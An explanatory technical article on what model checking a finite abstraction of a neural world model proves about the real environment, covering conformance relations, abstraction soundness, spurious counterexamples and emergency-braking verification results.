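# What a model-checked abstraction of a neural world model guarantees about the real environment

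## The finite model, the network and the environment

A neural world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment behaves, usually in response to an agent's actions. For a wheeled robot, the network might take the current position and a motor command and return the position a tenth of a second later. Engineers use such networks to plan and to train controllers, since a simulated crash does no damage. Some would also like to use them to prove that a car will never hit the obstacle ahead, or that an aircraft will stay on the runway. A common way to do this is to build a much smaller model with finitely many states and run it through a model checker, which is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite model and reports whether a formally stated property holds.

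Model checking proves a theorem about the small model only. Applying the result to the car also requires arguing that the small model represents the network and that the network represents the car and the road. Either argument can fail even when the proof is correct.

### Networks that predict and networks that render

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "world model" in AI to an early control system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with modern networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that the network generated. The term is now also used for large video generators, and people disagree about what it should cover. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world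 model to predict the next state, or a run of future states, from the current state and the agent's actions, so a network that only produces plausible video doesn't qualify. The state can be an image, a vector of numbers internal to the network, a list of physical quantities such as position and speed, or a set of symbolic facts.

Work on verification also uses "world model" for a network that generates images but does not predict motion. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, start from a loop with three parts. A camera P turns the physical state s into an image, a controller C turns the image into an action, and equations of motion f give the next state, f(s, C(P(s))). The equations are known, but no formula maps a car's position to the pixels its camera records. Geng and colleagues therefore replace the camera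 with a network trained to generate the image from the state, and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, do much the same, with extra inputs for conditions such as lighting. Both studies use a simulator in place of the real environment.

A network that predicts dynamics can predict the wrong position for the car, whereas a network that renders can only produce the wrong camera image. But a wrong image can lead to a wrong braking command, which then puts the car in the wrong place. With a rendering network, the handwritten equations of motion may also be wrong.

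### Why anyone makes the network finite

Position and speed are real numbers, so a network that takes them as inputs has infinitely many possible states. Running it from ten thousand starting points shows what happens from those points, but not from the ones in between. A model checker covers every possible state, but it needs a finite model to do so. Algorithms that construct correct-by-design controllers also need a finite model, as Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*.

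Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, reduce a neural network model to a finite one. Their network predicts the next state, and random noise then shifts the prediction a little. They divide the region of interest into cells, make each cell one state of the finite model, and add one more state for everything outside. For each pair of cells, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from any point in the first cell to the second. The finite model can be used to check much more complex properties than earlier methods for such networks, which by their account handled only simple safety properties and often ignored noise. Other groups have applied similar methods to neural controllers, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the approach to networks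 that generate sequences token by token.

The finite model grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, a model of distance and speed has 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues use this grid for an emergency-braking problem. A model with four variables would need 100 million cells.

### States, policies, labels and verdicts

In the university lecture *Model Checking*, Katoen (2019) defines model checking as an automated, systematic check of whether a formal property holds in a finite-state model. The model consists of states and transitions between them. The version most useful for agents is a Markov decision process, in which each state has a set of available actions and each action assigns probabilities to the possible next states. A policy is a rule that picks the action. Once the policy is fixed, only the random outcomes of the actions remain undetermined.

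States also carry labels, which are predicates such as "unsafe" or "at the goal". The property refers only to these labels, so it is important to get them right. If a cell straddles the edge of the runway, no single label is correct for all of it. Adams and colleagues therefore assume a grid in which no cell crosses the boundary of a labelled region.

Three forms of property cover most of the work on safety:

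- A safety property states that the system is never unsafe within T steps, where T is the horizon. In the taxiing problem of Akinwande and colleagues, the aircraft must never be more than 10 metres from the runway's centreline during 320 steps of a twentieth of a second.
- A reach-avoid property adds a goal. In a braking problem that Geng and colleagues study, the car must never collide with the vehicle ahead, and it must also come to a stop within a set distance of it. (A car that never moved would satisfy the first half.)
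- A probability bound puts a number on either: for instance, the robot delivers its package without a collision with probability at least 0.99.

For a property without probabilities, the checker either confirms that it holds or gives a counterexample. Katoen's *Introduction* (2007), from an earlier run of the same course, includes a small example. Three processes share a number x. One adds 1 while x is below 200, one subtracts 1 while x is above 0, and one sets x to 0 when it reaches 200. The property to check is that x always stays between 0 and 200. The checker stored 12,609 states and found a counterexample in which the second process tests x while x is 200, the third resets x to 0, and the second then subtracts 1, leaving x at −1. Ordinary testing could easily miss that ordering of events.

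When a model includes chance, the checker can also compute the probability that a property holds. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven, moved by the die, reaches the orchard. The full game has around 22,500 states, and with a fair die and the best policy the players win with probability 0.63. Volk and colleagues then replace each face's probability of 1/6 with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36, which gives an interval Markov decision process, the same kind of model that Adams and colleagues build from their network. The players' best probability of winning is now 0.43 under the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow, and 0.80 under the most favourable. The claim "the players can win with probability at least 0.6" is therefore true of the first model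 but unprovable in the second, because each face's probability can differ by up to 1/36, an error that would not be unusual in a learned model.

The tools for this work are mature, and the checker is rarely the weak point. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the main general-purpose checkers and describes uses well beyond computer science.

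### Two steps from the proof to the world

The argument involves three systems: the finite model (or abstraction), the network and the environment. Its first step runs from the abstraction to the network, and its second from the network to the environment. Model checking establishes neither step. Katoen said in a 2007 lecture that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and recommended testing the real system as well.

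The first step fails if the network can do something that the abstraction leaves out. For example, an abstraction built by sampling the network may miss a rare transition. Delgrange illustrates a failure of the second step with a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its world model predicts that a seldom-used shortcut is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but none appeared in the training data. Even a perfect abstraction of that network would contain the same mistake, and a checker would certify the route as safe.

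In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) base a programme for AI safety on this structure: a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier whose certificate holds relative to the world model. They rank world models from level 0, meaning no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. A trained black-box simulator is level 1. They think much better models are achievable, but there is dispute over whether such proofs can ever establish much about a complicated world.

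How strongly each step is supported depends on the evidence for it, which comes in three grades. A sound abstraction is proved to include every behaviour of the system it represents. A probabilistically faithful abstraction has a theorem that bounds its error, with a stated confidence over the random data used. An empirically faithful abstraction has agreed with the system in tests, but no theorem covers the untested cases.

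Adams and colleagues achieve soundness for the first step. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) reach the probabilistic grade in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. They learn a finite model of an unknown environment and bound how far its behaviour departs from the original. The confidence applies to the bound itself, so 99% confidence does not mean a 1% chance of a crash. A single chain can also mix grades. Akinwande and colleagues compute sound bounds on everything their rendering network can lead the car to do, but they compare the network with the camera only on held-out simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the two.

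### A toy vehicle

A property proved for the network can fail in the real environment. For example, a vehicle starts at position 0, positions of 10 or more are unsafe, and the property is "never unsafe within ten steps". The network predicts that the vehicle advances 0.9 per step, so it is at 9 after ten steps and the property holds. The real vehicle advances 1.0 per step, so it reaches 10 on the tenth step and violates the property.

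The finite model represents position in units of 0.05, so the danger begins at 200 units. Positions 0 to 199 are ordinary states, and a single state labelled "unsafe" stands for 200 and above. The network's step of 0.9 is 18 units, and the abstraction allows steps of 17, 18 or 19 units (0.9 plus or minus 0.05). It is sound because it always includes the network's own step. The extra unit on either side is the kind of slack that arises when someone bounds a real network's output instead of computing it exactly.

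| System | Advance per step | Position after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Abstraction | 0.85 to 0.95 | 8.5 to 9.5 |
| Real vehicle | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Abstraction widened by 0.1 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 7.5 to 10.5 |

The checker computes which positions are reachable at each step and tests whether any of them is unsafe. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines safety over a finite horizon in the same way. The abstraction gets no further than 9.5, so the checker proves the property, even though the real vehicle reaches 10.

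The problem is the network's one-step error, not a mistake in the first step. The advance the network predicts differs by 0.1 from the one that happens. Over ten steps these errors add up to 1.0, but the proof had a margin of only 0.5. A one-step error below 0.05 would have been harmless. A more precise abstraction would not have helped. It would remove the slack and reach exactly 9.0, which would make the margin look larger without reducing the network's error.

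Putting the error into the model does help. If the network can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the abstraction must allow advances from 0.75 to 1.05, or 15 to 21 units. The model can then reach 10.5 after ten steps, so the proof fails. This is the correct result, because one counterexample available to the checker is ten advances of 20 units each, which is what the real vehicle does. Over nine steps, the widened model reaches at most 9.45, so the checker can still prove safety for that shorter horizon. This result does carry over to the vehicle, by the rule in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) that the target system cannot reach anything that a suitably inclusive model cannot reach.

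A proof can fail even when no accident would happen. Suppose the real vehicle advanced 0.8 per step. The network's error would again be 0.1 and the widened model would be the same, so the ten-step proof would still fail, even though the vehicle would be safe at 8. Geng and colleagues allow for this with a third verdict, "unknown", when the computed bounds include both safe and unsafe outcomes.

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses a similar widening but works in the opposite direction, starting from known dynamics and approximating them with a network. It adds a certified bound on the approximation error to the model as a disturbance, so that the network plus the disturbance covers the original equations. The bound can be certified because the equations are available to check the network against. The toy example assumes its figure of 0.1. For a real vehicle on a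 real road, nobody has the exact equations, so the figure has to come from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which they were taken.

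## Which properties carry over from a model to the system it stands for

In the toy example, the nine-step proof held for the real vehicle because the widened model allowed every position the vehicle could reach. Other properties need a closer match. In *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) survey the kinds of match that engineers use for cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and robots. They consider a relation between a model and a system useful if every property of some class that holds for the model also holds for the system. They also want the relation to be as permissive as possible, because requiring a perfect copy would rule out nearly every model worth checking.

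The same definitions apply to both steps of the argument. In the first step, the abstraction is the model and the network is the system. In the second, the network is the model and the environment is the system.

An output is what an observer records at one time step, such as a position or the label "unsafe". A trace is the sequence of outputs from one run. The same starting state and commands can produce many traces if disturbances are random, or if the model deliberately allows more than one outcome for a step.

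### Reachable sets and whole runs

The weakest relation is reachset conformance. The reachable set at step k consists of every output that a run can produce at that step. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the system's at every step, for every starting state and every sequence of commands.

Per-step safety properties carry over from the model to the system when this relation holds. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call it necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is sufficient because the model can produce every output the system can produce at a given step, so an output ruled out for the model is also ruled out for the system. It is necessary because, if the vehicle could be at position 10 on step ten and the model could not, the claim "not at 10 on step ten" would be true of the model and false of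 the vehicle.

The definition compares the sets step by step, so it also preserves timed claims such as "the car is clear of the crossing at step 30". Rausch and Oehlerking describe a weaker version that pools all the steps, so it preserves only the claim that the system never reaches a given output.

Reachable sets don't show which outputs belong to the same run. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff illustrate this with a pendulum in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. The pendulum hangs at rest with no torque on it, and a single disturbance in the first time step changes its angle to either a or −a. In their equations, the velocity at the start of a step determines how far the angle changes during it. The velocity is still zero at the start of the second step, so the second angle equals the first. The only possible traces are therefore (a, a) and (−a,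 −a). But the reachable set at each step is {−a, a}, so someone who knew only those sets would also have to allow for the impossible trace (a, −a).

Reachset conformance can mislead. Suppose a deliberately bad model has only the traces (a, −a) and (−a, a). Its reachable sets are identical to the pendulum's, so it is reachset-conformant, and the claim that the angle never exceeds a carries over correctly. But a checker could prove that the model always changes sides between the two measurements, which the pendulum never does. Many safety rules also relate two moments, such as "the car brakes within three steps of a warning".

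Trace conformance closes this gap by requiring every trace of the system to be a trace of the model, given the same initial state and commands. A single run of the model must match the system throughout, whereas reachset conformance allows a different run to match at each step. The bad pendulum model does not meet this requirement.

Trace conformance preserves properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens during a run, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If every trace of the model satisfies a formula, and every trace of the system is also a trace of the model, then every trace of the system satisfies the formula too. For systems with discrete states, the textbook theorem that Rausch and Oehlerking cite assumes that runs never end. For systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, they expected the same result but found no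 published proof.

### Matching states as well as outputs

A simulation relation pairs the states of the system with states of the model. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) gives the conditions. Every starting state of the system has a partner among the model's starting states. Partners have the same labels. Whenever the system can move from s to t, the model can move from any partner of s to some partner of t. The model may have moves that the system lacks. When the abstraction is a grid, the natural pairing matches each point with the cell that contains it. The conditions concern one transition at a time, so a proof of simulation doesn't have to enumerate runs.

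Simulation preserves more properties than trace conformance does because it also depends on what could still happen from a given state. Claims about these possibilities can be written in branching-time logics such as CTL*, which adds two quantifiers to the operators above: A, for "on every run from here", and E, for "on some run from here". Simulation preserves all formulas that use only A of these quantifiers, which form the fragment called ACTL*.

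Rausch and Oehlerking show how the relations differ using three small models whose output oscillates. The first follows one of two fixed waves forever. The other two can switch between the waves after each half-period. In the early-choice model, the next half-wave is fixed in advance, while in the late-choice model it stays open until the last moment. All three models have the same reachable sets. The two switching models also have the same traces, most of which the fixed model cannot produce. Yet the early-choice model does not simulate the late-choice one, because halfway through a swing the late-choice model can still follow either wave next, and no state of the early-choice model has both options open. The claim "at mid-swing, the next half-wave is already settled" is therefore true of the early-choice model and false of the late-choice one, even though nobody could tell the two apart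 from their outputs.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use the term "simulation conformance" a little differently. Their model must reproduce the states and outputs of each run together, and the relation pairs each state only with itself. This preserves state-space properties, which are claims about quantities that the output doesn't show. The pendulum's output is a noisy reading of its angle, so a limit on its angular velocity is one such property. To check the relation against a real pendulum, someone must measure the velocity too.

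Many engineers settle for the weakest relation, reachset conformance. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) uses it for robot arms that press against a surface, because trace conformance and simulation are harder to achieve with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise. It is enough to carry over a property like "never touches the person". The relations are also equivalent when the model and the system are both deterministic and have a single starting state, since each then has only one run for given commands, but a model that covers a noisy system is almost never deterministic.

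Bisimulation, the strictest of these relations, requires one pairing of states under which the model and the system can each match the other's moves. It preserves all of CTL*, including claims with the quantifier E ("there is a path"). One of Grumberg's examples is that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a reset. For a mobile robot, the equivalent would be that it can get back to its charger from anywhere it goes. Simulation is too weak to guarantee this, because the model's extra moves might include a way back that the robot does not have.

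| Relation | What the model must match | What carries over to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | The outputs possible at each step | Per-step safety |
| Trace conformance | Every complete sequence of outputs | Linear temporal logic |
| Simulation | Every move from every paired state | Also branching-time claims about all runs |
| Bisimulation | The same, in both directions | Also claims that some run exists |

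None of these relations preserves probabilities. For example, two vehicles that can either drive on or crash at each step are bisimilar because they have the same possible moves, even if one crashes with probability 0.01 per step and the other with probability 0.5. Over ten steps, the first crashes with probability about 0.1 and the second with probability above 0.999. A probabilistic bisimulation would also require related states to have equal probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. Rausch and Oehlerking leave stochastic relations out of their survey, partly because these relations need different arguments.

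An interval Markov decision process doesn't require exact transition probabilities, only intervals that contain the true ones. If they do, the checker's worst-case figure is a valid bound for the system. For instance, the lower winning probability in the board game of Volk and colleagues holds for any die whose probabilities lie within their intervals.

### Which way a proof travels

A model covers a system if it can do everything the system can do, under whichever relation applies. A claim that holds for all of the model's behaviours then holds for all of the system's. For example, if every run of a car is also a run of the model, and no run of the model ends in a collision, then no run of the car ends in a collision.

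Claims that some behaviour exists carry over from the real system to the model, but not necessarily from the model to the real system. If a real car can stop within 40 metres, a model that covers it can do so too, but the model may also contain stopping runs that the car cannot produce. Grumberg derives this rule from the first one, because "some run stops in time" is the negation of "every run fails to stop in time". Existence claims are easy to establish on the real system, since one successful test drive is enough.

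Some universal claims are worth little without a check that the situation they describe can occur. One of Grumberg's examples is "every request is eventually granted", which holds trivially if nobody ever makes a request, so she pairs it with a check that a request can occur. Similarly, "the car brakes whenever a pedestrian appears" is true of a model in which pedestrians never appear. A covering model can prove the braking rule, but whether a pedestrian can appear has to be checked on the system itself.

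The claim that a safe policy exists combines the two kinds. It means that some choice of actions is safe under every outcome those actions might have. Extra outcomes in the model only make this harder to prove, so they don't undermine the result. Extra actions can invalidate it because they make the claim easier to prove. For example, if the model's brake is stronger than the real car's, the policy might depend on that extra braking. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff avoid this problem by comparing the two systems under the same commands.

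A model that omits some of the real system's behaviours cannot be used to prove that the system is safe. Delgrange's warehouse network, which omits the forklifts in the shortcut, is an example. So is a collection of ten thousand recorded drives, if someone treats it as a complete model of the car. But if every behaviour in such a model is genuine, any crash it contains is a real crash. A model that includes every real behaviour gives reliable proofs of safety, but its counterexamples may not be real, because it may also include behaviours the system doesn't have.

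*2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) describes a finite model with two kinds of transition between groups of states. A "may" transition joins two groups if at least one state in the first can move into the second. A "must" transition joins them only if every state in the first can. The checker uses may transitions to prove that a property holds on all runs, and must transitions to prove that a run with a given property exists. Any answer of true or false carries over to the system. If the groups are too coarse to decide, the checker answers "indefinite".

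### Counterexamples that the system cannot reproduce

When a checker refutes a property on a covering model, the counterexample may be spurious, meaning no run of the system corresponds to it. This happened with the slow but safe vehicle at the end of the toy example.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The property to check is that the light is red infinitely often, which holds for this light. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because the light can move from green to yellow, "go" needs a transition to itself. A checker then finds the run red, go, go, go and so on forever, and reports that the property fails.

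To remedy this, they test each counterexample against the original system and split an abstract state whenever the test fails. The test follows the abstract path while tracking which of the system's states are still possible. In an example that Grumberg works through, twelve states are divided into four groups, each an abstract state, and the path visits the groups in order. States 1, 2 and 3 are possible at the start, then 4, 5 and 6, and then only 9. State 9 has no transition into the fourth group, so the path is spurious. The error arises because the third group combines 9 with a state that does have such a transition but that this path cannot reach. Separating the two states removes the spurious path, and the checker runs again.

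Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two existing versions of the checker could not handle. The method found a subtle error in the design after three rounds of splitting.

For a finite system, this loop always terminates with a proof or a genuine counterexample. A network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many states, so the loop may never terminate, although people can still run the network and compute which states a path allows. They can't compute this for the real environment. An engineer can try to reproduce a predicted crash on a test track, and if the car crashes, the counterexample was real. If it doesn't, the conditions may simply have been slightly different, so deleting the crash from the model would be risky.

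### Why progress is harder to prove than safety

The traffic light property is an example of liveness, the claim that something good eventually happens. Liveness is a claim about all runs, so if it holds for a covering model, it also holds for the system. But it is hard to prove for the model, because the model's extra runs often include one in which nothing happens.

Suppose a robot creeps towards a dock 2 units away. The network predicts that it advances 0.1 units per step, with a one-step error of at most 0.1. A model widened by that error allows advances from 0 to 0.2, so the robot could stand still forever in the model, and we cannot prove that it eventually docks. If the error is at most 0.05, the robot must advance at least 0.05 units per step, so it docks within 40 steps.

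Even then, a coarse grid can make the proof fail. If the cells are 0.5 wide, a robot that has just entered a cell will still be in it one step later. The abstraction therefore needs a transition from the cell to itself, and the checker finds a run that stays there forever, just as the traffic light stayed on "go". Cells no wider than the robot's smallest advance would fix this, but a single variable would then need at least 40 of them.

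Another option is to add a fairness condition, which excludes runs where a move is available infinitely often but never happens. The proof then covers only the model's fair runs, so someone has to show that the system's own runs are fair, which an ordinary simulation relation does not do. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) extends five kinds of safety-preserving simulation relation so that they also preserve liveness.

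Runs that stop cause a different error. If the robot's battery dies, it has no next state for the model to match, so a model that always keeps moving still counts as covering the robot under simulation. A proof that the model docks would then not hold for the robot. Grumberg prevents this by requiring every state to have a successor. A robot with a dead battery must then appear as a state that repeats forever, and the model needs a matching state. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) applies the simulation theorem to Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes. Petri nets can deadlock, so the paper first transforms their state graphs to avoid the same error.

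A property with a fixed deadline is easier to carry over. For example, "the robot is in the dock at step 40" is a per-step claim. It holds in the model if the model's entire reachable set at step 40 lies inside the dock, and reachset conformance is enough to carry it over to the real system.

### Coverage passes along a chain, if it holds

Coverage is transitive. If the abstraction can do everything the network can do, and the network can do everything the environment can do, then the abstraction can do everything the environment can do. A universal property proved for the abstraction would then hold in the environment, with no errors to add up across the two steps.

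The weaker relation determines which properties carry over the whole chain. Simulation implies trace conformance, provided runs do not simply end, and trace conformance implies reachset conformance. If the abstraction simulates the network but the network is only reachset-conformant to the environment, the chain preserves only per-step safety.

The two comparisons must also cover the same commands. Rausch and Oehlerking define trace conformance over the inputs that the model accepts, and note that it is transitive only if the input sets are equal. If engineers compare the network with a real vehicle at commanded speeds up to 10 metres per second, but then build an abstraction of the network for speeds up to 15, the two comparisons together guarantee nothing about the vehicle between 10 and 15, however carefully they built the abstraction.

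The larger difficulty is that a trained network usually doesn't cover its environment. Training typically rewards a low average prediction error. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff write that classical models fitted to data also describe a system well on average but do not bound how far it can deviate from them. A network that returns a single next state has exactly one run for each starting state and sequence of commands, so it can cover an environment with randomness only if the randomness never affects the outputs. More often the network predicts some things that never happen and misses some that do, so neither proofs nor counterexamples carry over to the environment.

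A sound abstraction of such a network may also fail to cover the environment. The toy abstraction included the network's advance of 0.9 but not the vehicle's 1.0. A cruder method of bounding the network might have allowed advances of 0.8 to 1.0. That abstraction would have covered the vehicle by luck, and the false ten-step proof would have failed. A more precise method would have described the network better but removed this protection.

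Widening the network by its error bound restores the chain, as in the toy example, because the widened network covers the vehicle's behavior, and so does any sound abstraction of it. The widening has to come before the abstraction, because an abstraction of the network alone is not guaranteed to cover that behavior, even if someone reports an error bound separately.

A rendering network's images don't have to match the camera's exactly, because they affect the car only through the controller's commands. The model covers every position the car can reach if the equations of motion are right and, for every state, the commands the controller issues on the generated images include the one it would issue on the real image. This condition is weaker than pixel-for-pixel accuracy, but an average measure of image quality doesn't establish it, because the model could miss a crash if even one command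 is missing.

According to Rausch and Oehlerking, a formal proof that one system conforms to another requires knowing the inner workings of both. That knowledge is available for the abstraction and the network, whose weights completely describe what it computes, but for a road or a warehouse only measurements are available. A single recorded run that the model cannot reproduce disproves trace conformance, but agreement with finitely many runs does not prove it. Lützow and Althoff accept the same limit for reachset conformance, which they can check for the samples they have but not prove in general.

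Engineers can widen the model until it covers all their recordings, or use approximate relations, which tolerate a bounded difference but require the model to satisfy a stricter property. Widening makes the model less informative. If it allowed every behaviour, it would cover any environment, but engineers could not use it to prove anything about that environment.

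## Abstractions proved to cover everything the network can do

Engineers can read every weight of a trained network, so they can support the first step with a proof instead of tests. An abstraction of a network is sound if it has a transition from one cell to another whenever the network can move from some point in the first to some point in the second. If each cell also has a single correct label, the abstraction simulates the network, so any property proved for all runs of the abstraction also holds for all runs of the network, including those through states that nobody has tested.

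A path to an unsafe cell may be spurious, so a sound method can leave cells undecided. Researchers compare these methods by how many cells they leave undecided and how long they take.

An engineer can account for an abstraction's error by adjusting the property before running the checker, instead of putting the error into the abstraction's transitions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a general recipe for this. For instance, if the finite model could be off by half a metre, the engineer would require it to stay below 9.5 metres instead of 10. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, point out that for models with probabilities, tracking the error separately like this usually gives weaker guarantees than building it into the model.

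### From cells to transitions

Much of the work on camera-guided systems builds on the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, by Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021). Their aircraft taxis down a runway in a flight simulator. A controller network uses a tiny camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a steering angle. To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, which are extra inputs for anything else that changes the picture, such as whether a painted dash is in view.

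Joining the generator to the controller produced a single network that takes four numbers and outputs a steering angle. The positions and headings were then divided into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verification tool computed bounds on the steering angle that hold for every position and heading in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.

Such a tool works through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 3, the result must lie between −1 and 4. If the neuron outputs zero for negative values, as many do, its output lies between 0 and 4, and the tool uses that interval as an input range for the next layer. Better tools also track how the values depend on each other, and split a cell into pieces when its bounds are too loose.

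Katz and colleagues use the lowest and highest steering angles for a cell in the equations of motion to calculate a rectangle that contains every possible next state. They add a transition from the cell to each cell that the rectangle touches. They then mark the cells off the runway and work backwards, marking every cell that has a transition to a marked one. Any cell still unmarked at the end is safe. This showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided it starts out pointing roughly straight ahead.

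Each stage of the construction can add behaviour but never remove it. The rectangle is usually larger than the true set of next states, partly because it combines the steering angle from one corner of the cell with the heading from another. Rounding it out to whole cells enlarges it further. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both enlargements. They bounded the network and the equations of motion together, and treated several time steps as one large network so that they rounded to cells less often. From one starting cell, the original method gave 55 possible cells after two steps, and theirs gave 25.

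The slack can make it impossible to prove safety. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake for an obstacle, using cells that each covered 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. When they rounded to cells after every step, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a slow car 60 metres from the obstacle. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres. If it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it crosses into the next cell, so the abstraction must include that transition. But the abstraction doesn't record that the car has only just crossed the edge or that it has slowed down. In the new cell, the car may again be at the edge nearest the obstacle and moving at 0.3 metres per second. The abstract car can therefore cover 60 metres and hit the obstacle after about 100 steps, or five seconds. Under the equations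 of motion, the car would stop within three steps, after moving less than 3 centimetres.

Rounding after every second step proved that cell and 383 others safe. Rounding after every third step proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Random simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Longer sequences of steps between roundings took too long to analyse.

Cai and colleagues then tried having the controller make 10 decisions per second instead of 20, so that the car moved further between decisions. The number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7%, but the undecided share of the grid fell from 38.7% to 7.4%.

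### Probability intervals for networks with noise

If random noise shifts the network's prediction, almost any cell may be reachable from any other, so a list of possible transitions would be useless. The abstraction has to bound the probability of each transition instead. Adams and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

In a one-dimensional example, the network predicts a next position between 4.0 and 4.6 for all the points in some cell, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability of landing in the cell from 5 to 6 is highest, about 0.21, when the prediction is 4.6, the closest it gets to the middle of that cell. The probability is lowest, about 0.02, when the prediction is 4.0. The interval from 0.02 to 0.21 therefore contains the correct probability for every point in the starting cell. Adams and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works in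 several dimensions, so they need to evaluate a formula at only a few points instead of searching the whole cell.

The checker finds the policy with the best worst-case probability of satisfying the property and computes a lower and an upper bound on that probability. Adams and colleagues prove that if the system, meaning the network plus the Gaussian noise, starts anywhere in the region and follows this policy, the true probability lies between the two bounds. They trained their networks on data from nonlinear systems, including a model of a car, but those systems do not appear in the theorem. The theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the car if the network predicts the car's turns badly or if real gusts of wind don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

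Smaller cells bring the two bounds closer. To avoid an enormous grid, Adams and colleagues start with large cells and split the ones that contribute most to the uncertainty. For the car, which had to overtake an obstacle, they ended up with about 10,000 cells, a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would need. This took 36 minutes on a laptop processor. A system with five variables, modelled by networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, needed about two hours and 15,000 cells.

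Gracia and Lahijanian define soundness for abstractions of this kind. For every point in a cell and every action, the system's actual probabilities of landing in each cell must be among the distributions that the abstraction allows. Probability intervals meet this condition, but they also allow distributions that the system cannot have. In one of their examples, the noise falls into five equally likely ranges, and whenever it falls in the fifth, the system lands in one of two particular cells. Together, those cells must therefore have a probability of at least 1/5. But it isn't certain which of the two the system will land in, so each has a lower bound of zero, and the intervals allow a distribution in which neither is ever reached. If those cells were the goal, the checker would underestimate the guaranteed probability of reaching it.

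Their solution is a model that moves to a group of cells with a fixed probability, and the checker then assumes the worst cell in the group. They prove that, for the same grid, this model never gives looser bounds than intervals do, and it is often faster to solve.

### The emergency-braking results

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues returned to the braking problem and settled every cell that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. The state consists of the distance to a stationary obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel camera image. A second network turns this estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1, twenty times per second. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero.

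Akinwande and colleagues began by simulating 5,000 random starts in each cell. If any of them ended in a crash, they counted the whole cell as falsified, even though parts of it might be safe. For the other cells they computed bounds forwards in time, and split a cell when its bounds were too loose. If this failed, they worked from both ends, bounding the states the car could reach by some intermediate step and then showing that none of these could lead to a collision in the time left. This combination settled 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they proved safe. Treating several steps as one network, which had helped Cai and colleagues a lot, settled only three, and they don't yet know why.

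| Source of images | Checked by | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In most of the falsified cells, the car is too fast and too close for any controller to stop it in time. These cells make up nearly a third of the grid. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

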